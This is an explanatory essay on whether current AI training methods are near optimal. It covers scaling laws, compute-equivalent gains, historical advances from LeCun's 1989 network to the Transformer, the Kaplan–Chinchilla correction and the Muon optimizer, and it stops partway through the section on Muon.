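# Are current methods of training AI near optimal? The record of better methods and whether it could end

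## What "near optimal" means for a training method

A training method is the whole procedure for turning computing power into a trained AI model, including the network's design and size, the rule that adjusts it, the text it learns from, and the stages of training. AI models have improved partly because developers use more computation for training and partly because researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same computation. It is an open question how close today's methods are to the best possible ones. If the gap is large, models could still improve a great deal on existing hardware; otherwise, further progress has to come mostly from more hardware and more data.

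### How a language model learns, and what that costs

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave every token in it the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers usually measure the loss on text that was not used in training.

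Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the software calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss. A rule called the optimizer then uses this information to adjust all the parameters slightly. The standard runs of Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each batch. Developers call this stage pre-training and follow it with others, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded.

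The choice of text is also part of the method. In 2019 the open data set OpenWebText held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 open collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used trained classifiers to pick the passages most likely to help a model. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, compares such changes in data with the changes researchers made to the models themselves over the same years.

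Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training uses. For the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a simple count gives a good estimate. To process one token the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working backwards to find the direction of change costs about twice that, 4N. With D tokens of training text the total is

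C ≈ 6ND

so a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of these quantities. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

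L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the part due to limited text and training steps. A and B set how big these parts are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

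For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, so the predicted loss is 1.94. These constants imply that halving the part of the loss above E takes about ninety times as much compute, even if the developer divides that compute between model size and data in the best way.

Some floor on the loss must exist, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but E is only an estimate of it, made by extending a curve far past any model that anyone has trained. It therefore doesn't establish that a model at 1.94 has almost no room left to improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) collects published estimates of E that run from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of that spread reflects different texts, but a second group that refitted Hoffmann's own data got 1.8 where the original had 1.69. *Algorithmic progress in language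 models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) leaves E out of most of its fits because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably. Even an exact value of E would only bound the loss, without establishing how much compute another method would need to get close to it.

### Balanced, best known, or near the limit

"Near optimal" can mean three things when applied to current training, and they differ a lot in strength. The "balance" claim is that, within a fixed method, developers split their compute well between model size and data. The "best-known" claim is that nobody currently has a better method. The "limit" claim is that no possible method could do much better on the same hardware and data.

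Balance is the easiest to check, because it takes only a fitted formula. Suppose the budget is again 5.9 × 10²³ operations. With Hoffmann's constants, the lowest loss it can reach is 1.93, with roughly 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Using the same budget for 280 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens gives 1.98. Although the difference in loss is small, a balanced run would reach 1.98 with little more than a quarter of the compute. Developers made this kind of error until the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022. The right balance also depends on the method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, an alternative to the usual next-token models, and finds that they should be trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla rule prescribes and be correspondingly smaller.

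Showing that a method is the best known requires comparing it with others, and a fair comparison is hard to arrange. Every method has settings that need tuning, such as the size of the optimizer's steps. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits scaling laws to only the best run at each combination of size and data, meaning the best among the settings tried. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the search over settings used about as much compute as the experiments behind the scaling law itself. Poor tuning can make a decent method look bad for years. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common optimizer, was much worse for Transformers than the more elaborate Adam, but Gundlach and colleagues cite later work in which the right settings removed most of the gap.

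No experiment can directly confirm that current training methods are near optimal, because the claim covers methods nobody has invented, but one much better method would refute it. The claim also depends on what counts as a method, since one that may filter, rewrite or generate its own training text has more room to improve than one that must use a fixed set of text. Theoretical bounds can help, but they depend on assumptions about the data and the machine.

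A hypothetical laboratory in 2016 could satisfy the weaker claims even though the limit claim was false. It trains LSTMs, the strongest language models of that period, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. It splits its compute perfectly between model size and data, so its training is balanced, and it uses the best method anyone knows. A year later other researchers publish the Transformer, in which each position in the text can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same data and compared the compute they needed, each on its own best frontier. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5. The laboratory could not have learned of this gap from its own scaling curve.

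A power law also fitted the LSTM results well, explaining 98 per cent of the variation, against 99.9 per cent for the Transformer. A smooth fit shows that one method behaves regularly as it grows. The constants A, B, α and β describe that method's behaviour, and a different method has different constants. Kaplan's law was smooth over more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the accompanying advice on how to balance model size and training data was wrong.

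Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing a Transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. This suggests there is little to gain from reshaping Transformers of a given size, but it is weak evidence about other designs. The same experiments included LSTMs, which matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both of their exponents were below one half, the value that theory suggests for simpler cases, and wrote that future training approaches should try to raise them.

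A better argument for the limit claim uses the exponents in scaling laws. Several studies found nearly the same exponents across different architectures and optimizers, and much theoretical work traces the exponent to properties of the data. The diffusion models also have exponents close to those of ordinary language models. If the data determines the exponents, a new method can lower A and B but cannot make the curve steeper, so the best future gains would be smaller than the LSTM case suggests. The evidence is mixed, because the LSTM and the Transformer had different exponents on identical data. The argument also leaves out improvements to the data, which can be part of a new method.

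### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare methods by converting a difference in loss into a difference in compute. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

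Two invented examples show why the gain has to be a function. Let the old method follow

L = 1.7 + (C/10¹⁸)^−0.1

with the budget always split in the best way between size and data. One new method lowers the part of the loss above 1.7 by 6.7 per cent at every scale and leaves the exponent alone. On a chart with logarithmic axes and the 1.7 subtracted, its line runs parallel to the old one. Because 2^−0.1 is 0.933, a 6.7 per cent reduction is worth exactly a factor of two in compute, at every budget. Another new method has the same loss as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations but an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.1, so its line is steeper. Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) = (C/10¹⁸)^(1/6).

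| Compute, old method | Loss reached | Compute needed, parallel curve | Compute needed, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.70 | 5 × 10¹⁷ (gain 2) | 10¹⁸ (gain 1) |
| 10²¹ | 2.20 | 5 × 10²⁰ (gain 2) | 3.2 × 10²⁰ (gain 3.2) |
| 10²⁴ | 1.95 | 5 × 10²³ (gain 2) | 10²³ (gain 10) |
| 10²⁷ | 1.83 | 5 × 10²⁶ (gain 2) | 3.2 × 10²⁵ (gain 32) |

The steeper method is an example of a scale-dependent improvement. Below 10¹⁸ operations it is worse than the method it replaces. In a test at 10¹⁹ its gain would be about 1.5, and a laboratory would prefer the parallel method. Above about 6 × 10¹⁹ the steeper method is the better of the two. So "near optimal" has to refer to some scale of compute, because a method can be hard to beat in small experiments and still leave a lot of room for improvement in large ones.

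Real methods resemble both cases. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, over stochastic gradient descent on small Transformers, and the two optimizers had almost the same exponent. The LSTM and the Transformer had exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, which implies that the Transformer's gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Those models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and few people have tuned larger LSTMs. I would not extrapolate that doubling over many orders of magnitude without new experiments.

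Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites a paper in which filtering the training text helps small runs and hurts very large ones. Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a gain changes with scale. For mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only part of the network, Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of about 2 over an ordinary Transformer. Forethought points to two papers that put the gain at 7 and at 20, and in both it keeps growing with compute.

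The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. On Gundlach's assumptions, as mixture-of-experts models get larger, their gain over LSTMs grows while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2, even though the method doesn't change. The size also depends on how the gain is defined. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) hold the new method's compute fixed and estimate how much compute the old method would need to match it. For parallel curves this gives the same number as f(C). For the steeper curve in the table, a new run with 10²⁴ operations matches an old run with 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the gain is 16 where f(C) gives 10. They also warn that a gain on one benchmark may be narrow. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator gets better at arithmetic and perhaps at little else.

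Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A run of 10²⁴ operations with a gain of 2 has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ old-method operations. Ho and colleagues add this idea to the scaling law by assuming that each year of research has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, which amounts to assuming parallel curves. They also tried versions in which the exponents change, and these fitted the historical record almost as well, so the record alone does not show which version is right.

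Multiplying separate gains together can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four later refinements of the Transformer one at a time, the gains multiplied to 3.55, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes another exception in its newsletter. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can save a great deal of compute, but the larger model has to be trained first. Developers can then reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but they can't reach a higher level with the largest compute budget.

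### What forecasters disagree about

Training methods have improved for as long as researchers have trained neural networks, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has probably fallen several-fold a year recently. Forecasters disagree about how much improvement is left to find and about what will happen at handover, when AI systems take over research into training methods from humans. If large gains remain at that point, each better method could produce better AI researchers, who would find the next method sooner, but if few remain, even the most capable researcher would have little to discover.

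The Epoch AI newsletter post is fairly sceptical of the first possibility, arguing that large gains at fixed compute are probably quite hard to find because people would otherwise have found them already. This argument has some force, but it is based on what human researchers have achieved with the experiments they had the resources to run. The post accepts that a vast number of very capable AI researchers might do better. It still gives about a 15 per cent chance of progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year.

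The disagreement is harder to resolve because some improvements depend on scale. If past gains came mostly from running a few methods whose benefits grow steeply with compute on ever larger budgets, research at constant compute has achieved less than the reported rates of improvement suggest. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow the improvement of methods substantially. Forethought accepts much of that evidence but draws a less definite conclusion, because methods that do nothing useful at today's scales may start to work with larger budgets, and past discoveries are a poor guide to how many such methods exist. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

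Improvement would stop at the handover from human to AI researchers only if humans exhausted the useful methods at about the time AI systems became able to replace them. Some people find this unlikely because they see no reason for the two events to coincide. Others reply that the events may share a cause, since researchers use up the easiest discoveries in the course of making AI systems good enough to take over the research.

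## Training methods found between 1989 and 2022

The easiest way to measure how much a field has overlooked is to take an old system and apply what researchers learned later. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It was one of the first practical uses of backpropagation, the backwards calculation still used to find which way to change each parameter. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and improved its training using what researchers had learned in the 33 years since. He cut the error rate by about 60 per cent without enlarging the model. Ho and colleagues cite the result as evidence of how much training techniques have contributed to progress in computer vision.

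### The 1989 network with later methods

The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Twenty-three passes through the images took three days on the LeCun team's workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images have apparently disappeared, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST, a larger collection. His copy of the network misclassified 4.09 per cent of the 2,007 test images, somewhat better than the 5 per cent of 1989. He used 4.09 per cent as the baseline for his improvements, adding each change to the ones before it.

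| Change | Test error afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (rebuilt 1989 network) | 4.09% |
| Probabilities as outputs, with the matching loss | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimizer, with steps that shrink during training | 3.59% |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel, 60 passes | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU units, 80 passes | 1.59% |

The 1989 network had ten outputs, one per digit. Training penalised the squared distance between each output and its target, which was +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy made the network return a probability for each digit instead and used the same kind of loss as language models. The error on the training images fell to zero, but the error on new images rose a little, because the network was memorising its examples. AdamW more than made up for that rise. The largest gain came from adding slightly shifted copies of the images, which are harder to memorise,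 and from the longer training they made worthwhile. Dropout also reduces memorising. It switches off a random quarter of the signals going into one layer at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Karpathy replaced the activation function, tanh, with the simpler ReLU at the same time as he added dropout, but that swap made little difference when he tried it alone.

He also tried more data. With 50,000 images, the error rate fell to 2.74 per cent for the 1989 method and 1.25 per cent for the full set of later methods. The later methods made fewer errors when trained on the original 7,291 images than the 1989 method did when trained on nearly seven times as many.

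The gain required more compute. Eighty passes instead of 23 would have taken almost twelve days on LeCun's workstation. But extra passes alone barely helped the original method, so it could not have reached the same accuracy by training longer on the same images. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute-equivalent gain can be undefined when the old method levels off before it reaches the new method's performance. The individual steps are less certain than the total, because Karpathy judged all of them on the same 2,007 images, and the gap between 1.59 and 1.25 per cent is about seven images.

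LeCun's network was state of the art in 1989, but the same hardware could have supported one with less than half the errors if researchers had known the later methods. Karpathy fairly quickly ran out of methods that helped, however. Another normalisation technique and a miniature vision Transformer brought no substantial improvement, and he concluded that the next gains would have needed a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. He noted that many of the best-known inventions since 1989 only matter in much larger networks.

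### Making deep networks trainable

Each layer of a neural network transforms the output of the layer before it. Networks with more layers can represent more complicated functions, but researchers long considered them very hard to train. One workaround in the 2000s was to train the layers on unlabelled data first, so that the main training started from reasonable weights. Most people no longer needed this after a few simpler changes, mostly from 2010 to 2016, removed the underlying difficulty.

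To adjust an early layer, backpropagation carries a signal from the loss back through every later layer, and each layer multiplies the signal by some factor. If the typical factor is 0.8, the signal shrinks to about one part in 70,000 over 50 layers, and the early layers hardly learn. If it is 1.2, the signal grows about 9,000-fold, and the parameters jump around uselessly. Training a deep network therefore depends on keeping the factor close to one.

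Better initialisation keeps signals at a similar scale from layer to layer at the start of training. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random starting weight. If the weights have variance s², the variance of the sum is n·s² times that of a single input. With 1,000 inputs and s = 0.1, the variance grows tenfold at every layer. Setting s² = 1/n keeps the variance constant. LeCun's team already gave smaller starting weights to units with more inputs, but researchers worked out the right scaling for deep networks only two decades later.

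The activation function matters because its slope is one of the factors. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that was once the usual choice, has a slope of at most one quarter, so ten sigmoid layers weaken the signal at least a million-fold unless large weights compensate. Tanh has a slope of one at zero but flattens out on both sides. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an active unit has a slope of exactly one. ReLU switches off about half of the units, so the matching initialisation is 2/n. Karpathy's network had only four layers and lost little signal, which probably explains why changing to ReLU made so little difference there.

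Training changes the weights, so a good initial scale doesn't last. Normalisation corrects the scale at every layer. It subtracts the mean of a group of values, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a new scale and offset learned in training. Batch normalisation takes the mean over the examples in a batch. Layer normalisation takes it over the units that process a single token, which suits text better. The later RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction.

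Residual connections change what a layer has to learn. Instead of computing y = F(x), the layer computes

y = x + F(x)

and the slope becomes 1 + F′(x), so part of the signal travels back unchanged however many layers there are. Before this, adding layers could make a network worse even on its own training examples, although the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one. With residual connections, a layer that has nothing useful to add can simply keep F near zero. Researchers trained networks of more than 100 layers this way in 2015.

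Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2014, deals with differences between parameters. Stochastic gradient descent multiplies every gradient g (the slope of the loss with respect to one parameter) by the same learning rate η. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter and divides one by the square root of the other:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

step = η·m/√v

A parameter moves by about η per step whether its gradients stay at 0.001 or at 10. The constant β₂ sets how many recent steps the method averages over, roughly 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999.

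These advances look modest when measured by operations saved. Gundlach and colleagues found that normalisation and the choice of optimizer each gained less than a factor of two in a small Transformer. They add that some of these components contribute more to stability than to efficiency, and that they found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained by stochastic gradient descent with batches larger than 128. Their test was also mild, because the network was small and kept every other safeguard in place. The main benefit of these advances was to make large, deep networks possible, which a measure of savings at fixed performance does not capture.

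### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Text comes in order, and until 2017 most researchers assumed that a network should read it in order too. A recurrent network does so one token at a time and updates an internal memory after each. In the simplest version, the training signal has to pass back through one multiplication per token, so it fades over a long passage just as it does in a deep network. The LSTM, from 1997, protects its memory c with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token and its own previous output:

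c(new) = f·c(old) + i·g

Here g is the candidate for new content, i sets how much of it to write, and f sets how much of the old memory to keep. Another gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output. Because the update is a sum, information and training signals can persist over many steps, much as they do through residual connections.

Items in the memory could still fade quickly. With f at 0.95, only about 0.6 per cent of an item is left after 100 tokens. The network also has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, before later text makes clear which details matter.

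Researchers tried many ways to improve the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2016 comparison by Greff and colleagues as evidence that many variants brought little benefit. At the time, this would have been decent evidence that the design was close to optimal. Small modifications probably did have little to offer, but the much better design that came later was a larger change.

Researchers had already used attention as an addition to recurrent networks for translation. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the recurrence and built the Transformer around attention. At each position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position t should draw on an earlier position s, it multiplies the query at t with the key at s, number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length d:

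score(t, s) = q(t)·k(s)/√d

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at t is the weighted average of the values. If three earlier positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. After "the keys on the table", the next word should be "are", not "is", and attention lets the last position draw directly on "keys", however far back it is, without having to keep it in a running memory. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fell behind only on the later tokens of a passage.

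Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel in each layer, and a small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Since attention ignores word order, the model needs information about positions. Both parts of every layer have residual connections and normalisation. The Transformer therefore depends on the earlier work on trainability, and someone who had thought of it in 2005 would probably have failed to train a deep one.

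The Transformer's other advantage is that it can be trained in parallel. The whole text is known in advance during training, so the network can predict the next token at every position at once while blocking attention to later positions. An LSTM needs 1,024 sequential steps to process 1,024 tokens, while a Transformer with 48 layers needs 48, each made of large matrix multiplications that graphics processors handle well. Parallel training saves time but not operations, so the compute-equivalent gain doesn't include it.

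Attention compares pairs of positions in a text, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. For 1,024 tokens, each attention head compares about half a million pairs. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, these comparisons are a small part of the total computation as long as the network's width is well above one twelfth of the text length, which is about 85 in this case.

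### How large a model, and how much text

By 2020 the leading laboratories agreed on the Transformer, and the main question was how to use a growing compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that large models reached a given loss with fewer tokens than small ones. They concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop long before it finished improving. In their fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens.

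Developers broadly followed this advice. The table uses the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues collected, and its last row is their own model.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
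| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and noted which size had the lowest loss at every level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Two of these methods, the ones described here, found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50 and 0.49 respectively, which means that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Repeating the fixed-budget experiment on another web collection and on computer code gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

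The remaining approach derives the split from the fitted formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. A fixed budget C = 6ND ties the two quantities together, so D = C/(6N), and only N is free:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where the slope with respect to N is zero. Differentiating and multiplying by N gives

α·(A/N^α) = β·(B/D^β)

One per cent more parameters shrinks the size term by α per cent of itself. The same budget then pays for about one per cent fewer tokens, which raises the data term by β per cent of itself. At the best split these two effects cancel. Solving for N and D gives

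N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half. The published values of 0.34 and 0.28 give 0.45 for the model and 0.55 for the data, so tenfold compute should go into 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as their company's earlier model, Gopher. The formula shows where Gopher did worse.

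| Run | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Optimum of the formula at Chinchilla's budget: 32 billion, 3.0 trillion | 0.108 | 0.132 | 1.930 |

For Gopher, the data term multiplied by β is four times the size term multiplied by α, so shifting compute from parameters to text was bound to lower the loss. Chinchilla's size term was 0.03 higher than Gopher's, but its data term was 0.09 lower. The comparison slightly favours Chinchilla, because its training run took about 17 per cent more operations than Gopher's, counted as 6ND.

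The table also shows that only a large error in the balance between parameters and training data wastes much compute. Chinchilla has more than twice as many parameters as the formula recommends, but by the formula's estimate this wasted only about 16 per cent of the compute.

The test results matched the prediction. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0, and Chinchilla was worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two models also differed in optimizer (AdamW for Chinchilla, Adam for Gopher), slightly in tokenizer, and in their mix of the same sources. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test questions. A smaller experiment avoided most of these problems.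 At 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size given by Kaplan's rule, 4.74 billion parameters, and one of the size given by their own rule, 2.80 billion, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Using a model takes about 2N operations per token, compared with 6N in training. If users run three times as many tokens through a model as it saw in training, using it takes as much computation as training it did. A developer who expects that much use should choose a smaller model and train it on more tokens than the rule prescribes, and many now do.

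### The errors in both analyses

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier rule was wrong because of how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate. In most training runs the learning rate shrinks on a schedule, and the last, small steps lower the loss a good deal. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, long enough for 131 billion tokens. After 5 billion tokens of such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there. Short training therefore looks less effective than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version of this explanation.

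Tomer Porian and colleagues tested it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, then corrected the set-up one step at a time, in more than 900 runs. The table gives the exponent for model size, which Hoffmann found to be about 0.5.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
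|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduced result is Kaplan's raw fit, which had an exponent of 0.88. Kaplan's team knew that their batches were too large for some runs. They corrected for this, which lowered the exponent to the 0.73 in their published advice.

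The largest single error was leaving out a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team excluded this layer from their counts of both parameters and operations. One of their smallest models had two layers, a width of 128 and, by their count, about 0.4 million parameters. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds another 6.4 million. For a 48-layer model with a width of 1,600, the addition is only about 5 per cent. The omission therefore understated the size of small models far more than that of large ones, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it did. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Pearce and Song, who traced much of the discrepancy to the same omission of vocabulary parameters combined with the small scale of the experiments.

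Another part of the error came from the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate is usually raised gradually from a very small value. Kaplan's team used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, in every run. That was about as long as the whole training run should have been for small models, so these models needed extra text to get past the warmup. This inflated the data requirement for small models and made it seem to grow more slowly with model size than it does. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to as many tokens as the model had parameters.

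The last correction was to the optimizer settings. With half a million tokens per batch, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian's team tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size, and found that smaller batches also needed a higher β₂ in AdamW than the common 0.95. These changes closed the remaining gap. The learning rate stayed constant in these final runs, so the decay that Hoffmann's team had blamed cannot be essential to their result. Decay lowers the loss but doesn't change the best split very much.

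All of these faults distorted the results most for the smallest models, and together they changed the slope of the fitted line. The quality of the fit did not reveal the problem, because Kaplan's set-up produced a straight line that explained at least 99.8 per cent of the variation, about as much as the corrected set-up did. Kaplan's team had even excluded the vocabulary parameters because the trends looked cleaner without them.

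Hoffmann's analysis also has problems. The formula gives a published uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, while the fixed-budget method gives 0.462 to 0.534. A range only 0.001 wide is hard to believe for a fit to about 400 runs, especially when it doesn't overlap with the other estimate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the data and challenged these confidence intervals.

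For a model with 67 billion parameters, one of Hoffmann's methods calls for 1.5 trillion tokens, while the formula calls for 4.1 trillion. Rounding the constants also changes the result. For Gopher's compute budget, the paper states an optimum of 40 billion parameters, but the printed constants give 32 billion. Exponents of 0.339 and 0.2845, which round to the printed values, give 40 billion. These discrepancies had little effect on Chinchilla because its designers chose 70 billion parameters, at the upper end of their estimates, partly for computational reasons, and because loss changes very little near the optimal model size.

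### Two years with the wrong rule

Kaplan's paper appeared in January 2020 and Hoffmann's in March 2022. Between those dates, several of the best-funded laboratories trained their largest models on far too little text. They had good reason to get the amount right, since each of these training runs was among the most expensive in the field.

The error lasted partly because it barely showed in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute that Kaplan's rule wastes, assuming Hoffmann's fitted loss is correct. At 10¹⁹ operations, the two rules are almost equally good. Kaplan's rule needs 1.8 times as much compute as the balanced split at 10²¹ operations, and about seven times as much at 10²³. Kaplan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many.

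Those factors assume that developers followed the rule exactly, which they probably did not. At Gopher's budget, the rule would have given a model of about 800 billion parameters, but DeepMind chose 280 billion. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a saving of two to four times for the large models of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that nobody outside the laboratories knows which recipe developers used for many of the models.

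Scale cannot be the whole explanation, though. The largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets was about half a per cent of the compute used to train Gopher, so any laboratory able to train Gopher could have run that experiment first. This weakens Epoch AI's argument that people would already have found any large gains at fixed compute. Every large developer could have made a two- to fourfold saving without any new invention, but the method went unpublished for two years because researchers trusted a smooth curve.

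The case is weaker evidence for large future gains. A developer who already splits compute well between model size and training text has nothing more to gain from rebalancing them. Researchers have also checked this balance much more carefully since 2022, and independent experiments by Porian and colleagues found an exponent very close to Hoffmann's. Another error of this size in the balance is therefore unlikely. Most of the other settings that developers choose in small runs and carry over to large ones have had less scrutiny.

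## New optimizers and architectures since 2022, and how they fare in fair tests

Optimizers have had more scrutiny than most other training choices, because researchers regularly claim to have beaten AdamW, the standard optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten recent optimizers that their inventors reported to be 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, including eight reported to be twice as fast. Yet few large developers had switched by 2025. The notable exception was Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, which trained its Kimi K2 model with a version of an optimizer called Muon. Either most developers were missing a large saving, as they had before the Chinchilla correction, or most of the claims were too high.

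### How Muon works

Keller Jordan and colleagues published the optimizer Muon in 2024. Most of a Transformer's parameters are in matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through a layer. AdamW adjusts each number in a matrix separately, whereas Muon adjusts the matrix as a whole. Both optimizers keep a running average of the gradients, called the momentum.

The momentum M for one matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which turns one direction of the layer's input into one direction of its output. In symbols, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strength of each pattern. A few strong patterns often dominate M, so a step along M mostly changes the layer in those few ways. Muon makes the strengths equal and steps along UVᵀ instead:

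W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η·UVᵀ

W is the weight matrix, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Weak patterns then change the model as fast as strong ones.

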